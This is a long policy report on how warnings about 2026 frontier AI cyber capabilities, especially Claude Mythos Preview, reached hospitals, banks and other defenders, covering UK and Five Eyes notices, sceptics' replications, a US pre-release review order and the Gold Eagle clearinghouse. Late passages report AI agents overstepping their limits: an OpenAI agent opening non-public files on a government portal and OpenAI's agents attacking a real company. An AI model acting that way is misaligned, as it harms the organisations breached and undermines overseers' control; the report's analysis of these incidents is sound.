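Banks had a more direct route. The Bank of England convenes the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), whose members include the heads of the eight largest UK banks and representatives of the NCSC, according to The Next Web's *UK banks get their Mythos briefing within days*. After a meeting on 22 April, the group said the industry was "prepared", according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). On 15 May, however, the Financial Conduct Authority, the Bank of England and the Treasury told financial firms that they should be taking active steps and should be able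 to fix vulnerabilities faster and in larger numbers, including those in suppliers' products and open-source software. The three bodies did not name AISI, and stressed that they were not introducing new expectations.

CMORG had published its own guidance by 5 June, when Financial Institutions News' *Operational resilience group publishes frontier AI guidance* (2026) reported on it. CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026) reports that, at the request of the Bank of England's governor, Anthropic agreed to brief members of the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, on weaknesses that Mythos had found in the financial system's cyber defences.

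There is less evidence that findings reached defenders in the energy sector, although the Cooling Tower result concerned the kind of equipment that power companies use. The UK Government's *Energy Sector Cyber Security Strategy* (2026) appeared on 28 May, 15 days after that result. The NCSC helped develop the strategy, so the finding could have reached those drafting it. But the strategy is a four-year programme, better suited to replacing old control systems than to preparing for an attack that might be possible within months.

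In health, the first notice to name Mythos seems to have come from a different source. On 29 April, NHS England, which runs the health service in England, told its staff to make its public source code private by default by 11 May. Patient Safety Learning relays a report that researchers with access to Mythos had told NHS England about vulnerabilities in open-source software that the health service used. One of those researchers objected that hiding the code would not improve security. *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* (Digital Health News, 2026) reports that NHS England called the restriction temporary. Hiding NHS England's code would have done little for an individual hospital, because it would not repair suppliers' software.

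On 10 June, *Board and executive assurance* (Wechsler, 2026) gave hospital boards more useful and specific instructions than the ministers' letter had. NHS England attached a list telling boards to check that their hospital knew which systems it owned and who was responsible for each, set deadlines for repairing vulnerabilities, kept some backups offline and tested that it could restore them. The letter also recommended exercises to find out whether clinical staff could cope with a long disruption. But it did not mention AI, AISI or Mythos, and referred only to "geopolitical events and technology developments". A board could not tell from it that attackers' abilities had just changed, and one that had postponed the same work the year before could easily have done so again.

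### The American trail

The public record is much shorter for the United States. Some officials knew about Mythos's capabilities by 7 April, the day of the bank briefing at the Treasury. It does not seem to be public whether CAISI, the US institute, had tested the model for them. CAISI did publish findings on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

The next public step was a 22 June statement on AI and cyber risk from CISA, the National Security Agency and their British, Australian, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts. CAISI did not sign it, and the agencies cited no test by either institute. An American hospital reading the advice could not find out whether it drew on a CAISI result.

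### The Five Eyes statement

Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the United States share intelligence in a partnership known as the Five Eyes. In *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), the heads of six Five Eyes cyber security agencies predicted that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote.

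They did not define what would happen within those months. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* took them to mean that advanced hacking capabilities would be broadly available to the public within the year. The vagueness matters to the hypothetical hospital that needs 90 days to prepare, because its margin is about −30 days if attackers have the capability in two months and about 210 days if they have it in ten.

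The agencies recommended five actions:

- disconnect systems that do not need outside connections
- install security updates faster
- deal with old systems that no longer receive support
- limit who can access critical systems, and require strong authentication
- rehearse the response to an attack, on the assumption that some attacks will succeed

The agencies acknowledged that these actions "are not new". CyberScoop reported that the guidance had changed little in decades and that the agencies cited no secret sources for their prediction. AISI's test still supports the advice. The test network was easy to attack partly because it lacked ordinary protections, and AISI also recommended regular updates, access controls, secure settings and logging. The advice is less helpful to a hospital that already knows its scanners are too old but cannot afford new ones.

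The statement's main new use for hospitals was in persuading other people. The agencies told boards to give their heads of security authority and resources, so a head of security could cite the statement in a budget meeting. They also addressed suppliers, so an English hospital that buys scanners from an American manufacturer could point out that the manufacturer's own government had asked suppliers to act. The statement did not enable hospitals to do anything new technically, and NHS England's letter 12 days earlier had given more technical detail.

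The statement came late for anyone who had not already been warned. The margins below assume that preparation takes 90 days and that attackers got the capability around 7 September, when Anthropic's researchers think a comparable open-weight model arrived.

| Notice | Date in 2026 | Names AISI | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministers' letter to businesses | 15 April | Yes | 55 days |
| Ofcom's letter to operators | 21 April | Yes | 49 days |
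| Joint statement to financial firms | 15 May | No | 25 days |
| NHS England's letter to hospital boards | 10 June | No | −1 day |
| Five Eyes statement | 22 June | No | −13 days |

A hospital that acted on the ministers' letter would have been ready in mid-July, but one that waited for a letter from its own sector would have narrowly missed the date, which it had not been told about.

### Did relay become faster?

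AISI's July estimate of the open-weight lag was easier for defenders to use directly because it gave them a rough idea of how long they had, which neither the ministers nor Ofcom had done in April. A hospital could have planned around the estimate without waiting for a relay body to interpret it, but someone there would have had to read AISI's website.

AISI's findings on GPT-6 Astra followed in September. There seems to be no public series of dated sector notices for these or the July findings, as there was in spring, so it is hard to measure whether they reached defenders faster.

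The NCSC's companion post brought the December result from Zero Energy to the NCSC's audience without delay, but 89 days had already passed since Astra's rollout began. The result was more informative because of the harder simulations AISI had promised in April. It still came more than two months too late to be a defender's first notice of what Astra could do, and faster relay could not have made up for that because the test finished so long after the release.

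### What slows a finding down

Confidentiality causes the first delay. A developer would probably be less willing to give an institute an unreleased model if news of it could get out before the announcement. AISI could hardly have warned hospitals about Mythos Preview by name before 7 April, however early it had received the model. Its joint post with the NCSC suggests that an institute can avoid this delay by publishing general advice without revealing which model prompted it. It is not publicly known whether AISI had already tested Mythos Preview when it wrote that post.

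Classification can force an agency to leave the evidence out of a warning it publishes. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, and several other signatories of the Five Eyes statement also belong to intelligence services. They may know which criminal groups or states are experimenting with AI, but they could not put that in a public statement. The hospital's board would want to know how likely an attack is before it spends £300,000, and it cannot work that out from "months".

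The third obstacle is that people who test models rarely know the systems a particular sector uses. The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes one attempt to overcome this. For a month, specialists from AISI and the NCSC worked with staff from nine government organisations, who used AI models to scan their organisations' public code. The scans produced 407 findings and cost £13,000 in model usage, or about £32 per finding, not counting staff time. One critical flaw let an outsider run programs on a computer used to update a government service by posting a specially written comment. The organisations fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited them.

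Some findings were less serious than they first appeared because other protections were already in place. In one case, an AI agent lowered its rating of a flaw after finding a backup mechanism. Staff still had to check the results, and the UK Government concluded that the best findings depended heavily on human expertise, including knowledge of the wider context. For example, an AISI tester may be able to show that a model can break into a hospital scanner, but would need the hospital's engineers to say whether the scanner can be disconnected while patients are waiting.

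The exercise also depended on the code being public, which let the organisations share it with AI companies after little extra review. NHS England was restricting access to its own code because it feared the same models. Hospitals' systems are harder to examine this way because suppliers own much of their software and it is not public. The government planned to include private code and more departments in a second phase.

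## April to August 2026: were the warnings believed?

Several well-known security experts doubted Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview, partly because a developer that calls its model dangerous is also advertising it. Critics had raised the same objection about GPT-2 in 2019. The suspicion is reasonable, but a company can also profit from a true warning. To judge a warning, a hospital's head of security has to look at what else the developer did and what people outside the company found.

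### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether it is true or false. A costly signal is an act that the speaker would lose too much by doing if the claim were false. A carmaker that offers a ten-year warranty on unreliable cars will lose money on repairs, so the warranty is better evidence of reliability than a slogan.

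Suppose the head of security thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model is dangerous. Developers with a dangerous model publish a warning 90% of the time, and developers with an ordinary model do so 60% of the time, for the publicity. After reading such a warning, she should raise her estimate only to 39% (0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.42)). If the developer also does something that only 10% of developers with an ordinary model would do, her estimate should be about 79% (0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.07)).

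If a dangerous model means a 10% chance of an attack on the hypothetical hospital, the risk is 3.9% after the blog post and 7.9% after the costly act. The hospital should prepare at any risk above 5%, so only the costly act justifies the expense of preparing.

| What a developer does | What it costs if the warning is false | What can weaken the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes a blog post | Almost nothing | It brings publicity either way |
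| Makes a forecast that outsiders can check | Embarrassment when the forecast fails | Vague wording or no date |
| Gives outside testers access | The testers may report that the model is ordinary | The developer may limit what they can test or publish |
| Delays a release | Revenue comes later | The developer may not have been ready to sell the model |
| Turns customers away | Sales go to competitors | Scarcity can make the next model more desirable |

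Anthropic delayed general sale of Mythos Preview, but this may be only weak evidence that the model was dangerous. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* relays a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic was holding the model back until it had enough computing capacity to serve customers. If that is right, Anthropic lost little of the revenue that a delay would normally cost. Letting AISI test the model was better evidence, because AISI might have found nothing unusual.

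### The sceptics' case

Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* to the alarm over a graph from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The graph showed that Mythos Preview could complete software tasks that take people about 16 hours, but Marcus pointed out that it succeeded at them only half the time. He also cited a graph by the writer Ramez Naam, which showed that Mythos was "not actually far off trend" on Epoch AI's index of general ability.

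Both points are fair, but they have little bearing on break-ins. Ability that rises steadily can still reach a dangerous level, and a model can be on trend in general ability but well above it in one skill. Marcus himself thought Mythos "awfully good at coding relative to its predecessors". A 50% success rate is poor for a product, but an attacker who fails can often try again.

On 13 April, Bruce Schneier called the announcement "very much a PR play" in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* (Schneier, 2026), but he also thought that those who were panicking were right about the problem, even if nobody could predict the timing. In an interview that month, *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”*, he stressed the marketing and said that many smaller models were just as capable.

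Davi Ottenheimer, who writes the security blog flyingpenguin, was harsher. In "The Boy That Cried Mythos" and later posts, he accused Anthropic of making claims that only it could verify. Others suspected a political motive. Clive Robinson, commenting on Schneier's blog, feared that the alarm would push politicians into broad, badly written rules that would favour Anthropic. Such a motive would be a reason to check the claims, but it wouldn't show whether they are true.

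### Could smaller models find the same flaws?

The sceptics' main evidence came from AISLE, a company that sells its own AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort took flaws that Anthropic had publicised and showed the relevant code to small, cheap models. As AISLE's founder, Fort had a commercial interest in showing that customers did not need Mythos.

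Fort gave each of eight models the flawed function from FreeBSD, an operating system, and explained where the function's data came from. All eight found the flaw, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens. Fort then described FreeBSD's defences and asked how an attacker might exploit the flaw. The models gave plausible outlines, but none proposed splitting the attack across 15 network requests, as Mythos had done to get around a shortage of space. Fort did not ask them to build a working attack.

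The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder. Fort prompted the models to consider what happens when certain numbers grow so large that they wrap around, which is central to the flaw, but only one of the eight models recovered the full explanation.

After publication, a reader suggested showing the models the repaired FreeBSD code. Fort gave it to six models three times each, and in 12 of the 18 runs the model reported a vulnerability that was no longer there. False alarms matter because someone searching real software does not know in advance which function is flawed. If a program has 10,000 functions and one flaw, a model that wrongly flags just 1% of sound functions produces about 100 false alarms for one real find. Fort acknowledged that his results were an upper limit on what the models could do alone, and argued that a good system around the model could narrow the search and discard the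 mistakes.

Semgrep, which also sells code-scanning tools, tested models with less help in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). Five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, looked for the same two flaws. Each had eight attempts with the whole file and eight with only the flawed function.

| Test | What the models received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISLE | One function, with context or a hint | 8 of 8 models found it | 1 of 8 models explained it fully |
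| Semgrep, whole file | A file and a request to find the vulnerability | Right function as main finding in 2 of 40 runs | Right function as main finding in 1 of 40 runs |
| Semgrep, one function | The flawed function alone | The three closed models recognised it in all 24 runs | All three parts of the flaw in 4 of 40 runs |

Semgrep concluded that none of the models could find the flaws without "extremely revealing hints". Its own FreeBSD results support the sceptics more than that conclusion does, because the closed models needed no hint beyond having the function isolated for them. On OpenBSD, at least one of the four complete answers went on to declare the code safe.

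In a replication reported by The Decoder, Vidoc Security ran GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 inside an open-source coding agent, and Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs. The same model had missed it in all eight runs of Semgrep's whole-file test. The software and instructions around a model may therefore matter as much as the model, as Fort argued. But all three companies knew that a flaw was there, whereas Anthropic's model had to discover it.

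### One flaw in curl

Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, had no rival product to sell. Curl is a data-transfer program with more than 20 billion installations. Anthropic had offered open-source projects like his access to Mythos through the Linux Foundation. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Stenberg recounts that he never received access, so someone else scanned curl with Mythos and sent him the report.

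The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in about 178,000 lines of code. Stenberg's team spent several hours on them and judged three to be false alarms, one an ordinary bug and one a real vulnerability of low severity. Other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months. Stenberg concluded that the hype around Mythos was "primarily marketing".

Stenberg conceded that earlier tools had already found the easier bugs and that Mythos might do better elsewhere. New bugs are also unusually hard to find in curl. He still thought that any project that had not yet scanned its code with AI would probably find a huge number of flaws if it did, and that not scanning gave attackers time to find them first.

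Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* similarly concluded that the capabilities were already public and that defenders should prepare for that. The sceptics may have been right that Anthropic exaggerated its lead, but that would make the hypothetical hospital's position worse. The hospital had about five months of lead time if Mythos was far ahead of other models, but if smaller models could already do the same, it had none, and its margin was −90 days.

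### The reply from maintainers and testers

Mozilla provided the best evidence for Anthropic's claims. It credited Mythos Preview with finding 271 Firefox bugs, of which it rated 180 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low (*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, 2026). It also published 12 of its bug reports much earlier than usual so that outsiders could judge them. Mozilla had reasons not to exaggerate, because admitting so many flaws could embarrass a browser maker and fixing them took work from more than 100 people.

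A commenter on Schneier's blog noticed that the release notes credited only three bugs to Claude. Mozilla explained that it groups bugs found by its own team, and that three grouped entries for that version covered 316 bugs, including those from Mythos. The three bugs credited separately to Claude came from earlier work by Anthropic.

A single high-severity bug is usually not enough for a working attack on Firefox, because an attacker needs several bugs to get through the browser's layers of protection. Mozilla generally does not build exploits for the bugs it finds. Mythos repeatedly tried one known way past those layers and failed, because Mozilla had already redesigned that part of the browser. Anthropic had also reported that Mythos could turn Firefox bugs into exploits 72% of the time, but *Against credulous AI hype* points out that the test environment left out critical parts of the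 browser's defences.

Other tests suggest that Mythos was nevertheless furthest ahead at building exploits. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay by someone with a background in penetration testing (breaking into systems with permission), compares the results. On ExploitBench, which uses flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, Mythos achieved the most serious kind of exploit for 16 to 18 of 41 bugs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so for one or two. GPT-5.5 was close to Mythos on many other cyber tests and much cheaper to run. The essay also mentions that Schneier apparently advises AISLE, whose results he had cited.

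In Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*, Mythos ranked 15th of 17 configurations at finding a type of flaw that lets users see other people's records, for example by changing a patient number in a web address. Semgrep cautioned that it had graded Mythos by a different method and that the tool running Mythos was also looking for many other flaws.

Government bodies had no model to sell. AISI's tests supported part of Anthropic's claim, but the Five Eyes statement included no evidence that readers could check. However, AISI depends on developers for early access to models, which is a reason to have more than one tester.

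Schneier took Mozilla's result seriously. He called 271 "an extraordinary number" in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026), published on 29 April, and agreed with Mozilla that the technology could favour defenders if they could get fixes to users quickly. The title of a May interview quotes him as believing that Mythos was both real and marketing.

### The open letter of 27 August

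On 27 August 2026, more than 100 organisations warned in an open letter that AI-enabled attacks would become "far more widespread and sophisticated" in the coming months. OpenAI published the letter on its website as *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. The number of signatories had passed 120 by the next day, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI reveals group calling for greater cybersecurity protection against AI*, and later reached about 150.

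Most of the signatories named in press reports sell something the letter recommends. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell AI models, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services sell cloud computing, and CrowdStrike and Sophos sell security. Sophos representative Peterson, in *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, presented the company's signature as part of a long commitment to openness. Visa and Mastercard also signed, according to The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026). They have more obvious reasons to fear attacks on their own systems.

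The letter made requests of four groups:

- Every organisation should treat cyber defence as urgently as a serious incident and fix its most dangerous weaknesses. It should use cheaper models for broad checks and frontier models for the hardest problems.
- Security companies and their technology partners should help operators of critical infrastructure install AI defences and check that fixes work.
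- Governments should pay for defence where essential services lack money or staff, speed up trusted access programmes, and impose costs on attackers.
- Frontier AI companies should provide model access, funding, training and practical help, and share "credible threat assessments" with governments, security partners and open-source maintainers.

The advice to use cheaper models for broad checks is close to what Fort argued in April. The letter is meant to help hospitals, among others, but they are not on the list of recipients for threat assessments, so they would still depend on a relay body or a supplier.

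Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) found no commitments, deadlines or specific investments from the signatories. It also reported a request that AI companies give defenders their most capable models during major incidents, but the text on OpenAI's website two days later asked only for "responsible model access", which is easier to satisfy. Either the wording changed or Axios had a different version.

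The letter gave readers little reason to believe its warning, because its signatories gave up nothing and many could earn money if governments followed its advice. OpenAI did announce $1 billion in support for defenders a week later, though part of this was access to its own models. TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access* notes that the letter came one day after OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in. That report was a stronger warning, because in it OpenAI admitted that its own agents had attacked a real company.

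The letter was also late. If attackers gained a comparable open-weight model around 7 September, a hospital that started its 90 days of preparation on 27 August would have finished about 79 days after they did.

### Alarm fatigue

People stop responding to alarms when too many seem false, as nurses sometimes do with bedside monitors. Software maintainers had this problem with AI before Mythos. Anyone could ask a chatbot to find a "problem" in a program and send the result to its maintainers, who then had to spend hours disproving it. According to Fort, these false reports led curl to stop offering rewards for reporting vulnerabilities.

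Maintainers regained some trust when the reports became easier to check. Mozilla's system has the model write and run a test to trigger each suspected bug, and discards any it cannot reproduce. By May 2026, Stenberg was also receiving many high-quality reports from researchers who used AI.

General warnings are harder to check, and some readers were tired of them by spring. One commenter on Schneier's blog said they were exhausted by the marketing hype and tempted to "just pick a side and assume things". A few comments cannot show how security staff at hospitals or banks rate developers' warnings. Finding out would require surveying them about which warnings they had read, whether they believed them and what they did next.

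Successful preparation may also make fatigue worse. By the end of August, a British hospital could have seen three urgent warnings: the ministers' letter in April, the Five Eyes statement in June and the open letter. If it had prepared well and no attack had succeeded, its board might have concluded that the warnings were exaggerated. A head of security can counter this by keeping a record for the board of what the preparations fixed.

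### What made a warning credible

The most credible claims about Mythos were specific enough for outsiders to test. For example, a Mozilla engineer could run a test case and see the browser crash. Outsiders had no such way to check a prediction that attacks would become more sophisticated.

A claim's credibility also depended on who confirmed it and what they stood to lose. Mozilla's account was persuasive because it exposed weaknesses in Mozilla's own product. Stenberg's doubts were credible because he would have welcomed a longer list of bugs to fix. Both the warnings and the criticisms were more believable when they included inconvenient results, such as AISI's list of missing defences or Fort's false alarms on repaired code.

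A rough date also helped. In April, Alex Stamos of the security firm Corridor told Platformer that defenders had "something like six months" before open-weight models caught up. Anthropic's researchers later put the gap at about five months, so his estimate was close enough that a hospital could have planned around it.

A hospital can ask the makers of its scanners and record systems whether they have searched their own code with AI, how many serious flaws they confirmed, and when the fixes will arrive, even though the hospital cannot run Mozilla's tests or judge an exploit for Chrome.

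## June to November 2026: the US pre-release window and the Gold Eagle clearinghouse

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, asking AI developers to show the US government their most capable models before other defenders received them. The order also created a clearinghouse for software flaws, later named Gold Eagle. Some officials had heard about Claude Mythos Preview before the public did in April, but no rule set how early a developer should tell them about such a model.

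### How the pre-release window works

The order's text, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a voluntary procedure:

1. Officials develop classified tests of models' cyber skills and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building is covered. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting the national cyber director, the head of CISA and others.
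3. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

Developers can decline to take part, and the order rules out any requirement to get a licence or permission before releasing a model. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* suggests that developers might still join because they could influence the choice of partners and build credibility with national security agencies.

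The 30 days end when the trusted partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. Suppose officials get a model on day 0, the partners on day 30 and everyone else on day 90. A hospital that isn't a trusted partner might hear nothing until day 90, although officials would have been testing the model for three months.

Officials would also find it hard to warn that hospital earlier, because the tests are classified and nondisclosure rules apply to the government's access. The order lets officials share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but does not mention sharing them with hospitals or banks.

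### Thirty days or ninety?

An earlier outline of the order gave the government 90 days with each model, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*. Trump was due to sign that version two weeks earlier but postponed the signing after companies complained of overregulation. Davis Wright Tremaine found that the shorter window was the only substantive difference between the two versions.

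Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent disputed this account the day after the signing, telling senators that only the deadline for creating the clearinghouse had changed, from 90 days to 30, according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Bessent backs Trump's AI order, voluntary cyber callout*. Senator Mark Warner replied that the draft he had seen was "stronger than strictly voluntary". There may have been several drafts, but the account of a shorter window has better support because journalists had seen the outline.

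The table shows how the difference could affect the hypothetical hospital that needs 90 days to prepare, assuming that the developer uses the whole window and then releases the model to everyone, and that an open-weight equivalent follows about 122 days (four months) later.

| When the hospital hears | Margin against criminals who wait for an open-weight model | Margin against a state that can misuse the closed model at once |
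|---|---|---|
| On the day of release | 32 days | −90 days |
| At the start of a 30-day window | 62 days | −60 days |
| At the start of a 90-day window | 122 days | 0 days |

With the longer window, the hospital could have been ready for both kinds of attacker. But it would get the margins in the last two rows only if officials warned it on the first day, which the order does not require.

Developers had a reason to resist holding a model back for 90 days, since the delay could erase much of their 4-to-7-month lead over open-weight competitors. They would lose less of that lead if officials tested the model while developers were still finishing its safeguards.

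### A framework outsiders could not read

Agencies had until 1 August to design the framework for these reviews. On 3 August, the White House said they had met the deadline, but it did not publish the framework. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), officials would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The order classifies the tests and the threshold but not the framework. An official told Axios that unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

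Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies met officials in Washington to review it (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Attending the meeting does not mean a company has joined, and there seems to be no public list of developers that have.

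Some developers were already showing the government their models. Forlini reports that officials worked closely with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and that Google gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* describes these months as the formation of an "ad-hoc review regime". Without knowing when officials received the models, outsiders can't tell how much notice the reviews gave them.

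Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision to keep the framework private "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Hiding the tests themselves is easier to defend, because a developer that knew them could train a model to score just below the threshold. There seems to be less reason to hide the list of participants. A hospital that knew which developers took part could at least tell whether the government was likely to have examined a new model.

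The Congressional Research Service said the reviews could miss a danger if major developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the reviews are too short. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine said a classified threshold lets the government widen or narrow its reviews without telling the public. The firm also wondered whether officials would use a voluntary review to extract concessions from developers.

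### Foreign users lose access

Soon after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model derived from the more capable Mythos 5. Later in June, without waiting for the framework, the government placed both models under export controls and made Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access.

Forlini writes that the government effectively took both models off the market, then worked with Anthropic to improve their security before they returned. US export rules can treat giving technology to a foreign national as an export even inside the United States, which may explain why a restriction on foreigners affected everyone. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, published in mid-July, reports that the administration relaxed its order after some weeks. The full suspension therefore lasted less than six weeks.

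It came just as Anthropic was extending Mythos Preview to more foreign defenders. According to US media reports relayed by Euronews (2026), the organisations admitted on 2 June could include the European Commission.

How much these organisations lost depends on which models the order covered. Forlini names Mythos 5 and Fable 5, while The Record refers to Fable 5 and "Mythos models", which might include Mythos Preview. If the order covered Mythos Preview, the new partners abroad lost access to it within weeks of getting it; otherwise, they kept it and had to wait for the newer model. None of them seems to have described the effect publicly.

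Even a short interruption could use up a defender's margin. A hospital software company that was admitted on 2 June had about 7 days to spare before a comparable open-weight model arrived in September. If the company was outside the United States and could not work for three weeks, its margin fell to −14 days. But officials had cited security worries, and if the models' safeguards were weak, taking the models offline also kept them from attackers and gave every other defender more time.

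A foreign bank that checks its code with an American model now has to plan for losing access to that model at short notice. It could keep an open-weight backup, which no government could switch off but which would probably find fewer flaws.

### How Gold Eagle handles a flaw

The White House announced Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days after the order's deadline for creating it. The Treasury manages the clearinghouse, with help from CISA and the Pentagon. Officials said that it was already receiving reports. They have not published a full procedure, but their statements show roughly what would happen if an AI model found a flaw in the archive program where hospitals keep scans:

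1. The finder submits a report through a platform that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute helped to build. Gold Eagle can also look for flaws itself, using closed models such as Mythos, according to CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*.
2. Software removes duplicate reports and helps check that the flaw is real. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* explains that each report which meets CISA's requirements opens a case in VINCE, the system CISA already used to coordinate repairs.
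3. Engineers from government and industry decide which flaws to fix first.
4. They work on a repair, normally with the people who make or maintain the program.
5. The clearinghouse sends the fix to suppliers, government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. In July it was still building a way to distribute information without leaks.

The ranking method is not public. Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) notes that CISA has told federal agencies to rank flaws by demonstrable risk and by how easily an attacker could exploit them, so Gold Eagle may use similar criteria. A flaw that lets an outsider copy every scan from a thousand hospitals would then rank above one that crashes a single workstation.

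Gold Eagle handles flaws, so a hospital under attack must still report the incident through the usual channels. The route for reporting flaws was changing too. CERT/CC's *VINCE-NT Launching Soon*, a notice from Carnegie Mellon's coordination centre, said CISA would open a new platform on 17 September and require it for all reports to the agency after 17 November. People who had just learned the old system would have to switch.

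The White House (2026) launch statement mentions open-source partners and critical infrastructure companies but does not name any. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* inferred from the Treasury's statements that banks would be an early priority. CISA published a fact sheet on 14 August, but there seems to be no public count of the flaws that Gold Eagle has received, confirmed or repaired.

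A bank that sends vulnerabilities to Gold Eagle could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits, a lawyer warned in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026). Gold Eagle relies on the 2015 information-sharing law for protection, and a White House official told reporters in July that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if Congress let that law expire.

### Doubts about the clearinghouse

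A month after the project launched, Cybersecurity Dive asked security specialists what they thought of it. The table lists their doubts with the best answers from officials, people involved in the project and some of the specialists.

| Doubt | Answer |
|---|---|
| Companies already coordinate repairs well, and Congress gave the government's part of the job to CISA (Alex Stamos, Corridor) | CISA helps run Gold Eagle and says it supplements existing work |
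| Researchers outside the scheme will keep scanning whatever they like (Katie Moussouris, Luta Security) | It could still stop government agencies from duplicating one another's scans |
| Carnegie Mellon's centre has too few analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months (Moussouris) | Software will analyse and rank reports before they reach the analysts |
| A central store of unrepaired flaws is an attractive target for hackers (Moussouris) | Officials say they are designing the distribution system to prevent leaks |
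| The Treasury lacks the experience and the trust of researchers (Moussouris) | Large banks were among the first users of Mythos |

The shortage of analysts may be the hardest problem to solve with software. Even Mythos Preview often rated real flaws too severely. A program can merge 50 reports of the same flaw, but someone who knows hospitals may still have to judge whether that flaw endangers patients. Funding for more analysts is also uncertain. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Treasury did not specifically request money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

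Other programmes may compete with Gold Eagle or work with it. IBM and Red Hat have set up Lightwell, the Linux Foundation has Akrites, and the security company Chainguard has Athena. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, expected most people to keep reporting flaws directly to the maintainers and to use Gold Eagle when a flaw needed national coordination. He also thought the worry about false reports was "probably a bit outdated", because organisations had become better at filtering them.

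Even so, Lorenc saw an important role for the government in telling people about a vulnerability and what they can do about it. The government knows more than most companies about which industries criminals and foreign spies are targeting. For example, if the archive program's maker has gone out of business, Gold Eagle could tell hospitals to disconnect the program.

Moussouris thought a well-run clearinghouse could turn a mass of AI reports into something defenders can use, but advised the Treasury to limit its ambitions and record a baseline so it could measure improvement. For hospitals, one useful measure would be the number of days from the first report of a flaw until most hospitals have installed the fix.

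### Known flaws and future capabilities

Gold Eagle relays reports of flaws that somebody has already found, so its notices are not capability warnings. When the hospital gets a fix for its archive program, its technicians know what to install, but they don't learn whether next month's models will be able to move through the rest of the network.

The pre-release window could give that kind of warning, but the order keeps it separate from Gold Eagle and doesn't require officials who find a dangerous capability in an unreleased model to send advice through the clearinghouse. They could do so without revealing the model, for example by telling hospitals to test their backups and check their remote logins within a month. The notice wouldn't need to include test scores, and any hospital that acted on it would be better prepared even if the model were never released.

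Speed matters for known flaws as well. In March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive, the security company Mandiant found that fixes arrived an average of seven days after attackers could exploit a flaw. A hospital that needed two weeks to install the fix would be exposed for 21 days. If Gold Eagle brought the fix forward by ten days, the exposure would fall to 11 days. But a hospital with one technician might gain more from help with the installation.

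### Eighty-four days

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal. The government did not learn of this until 10 September, 84 days later. Many organisations delete their computer logs within a few months, so some of the records needed to work out what else the agent had done might have been gone by then.

The delay also affected organisations that the agent had not touched. Had they known about the incident sooner, other governments could have checked their own portals over the summer. For comparison, California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, though an agent opening files might not meet the law's definition.

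Late disclosures like this one, from OpenAI and other developers, put pressure on the Super Intelligence Force, the AI task force that Trump announced on 4 October. The task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

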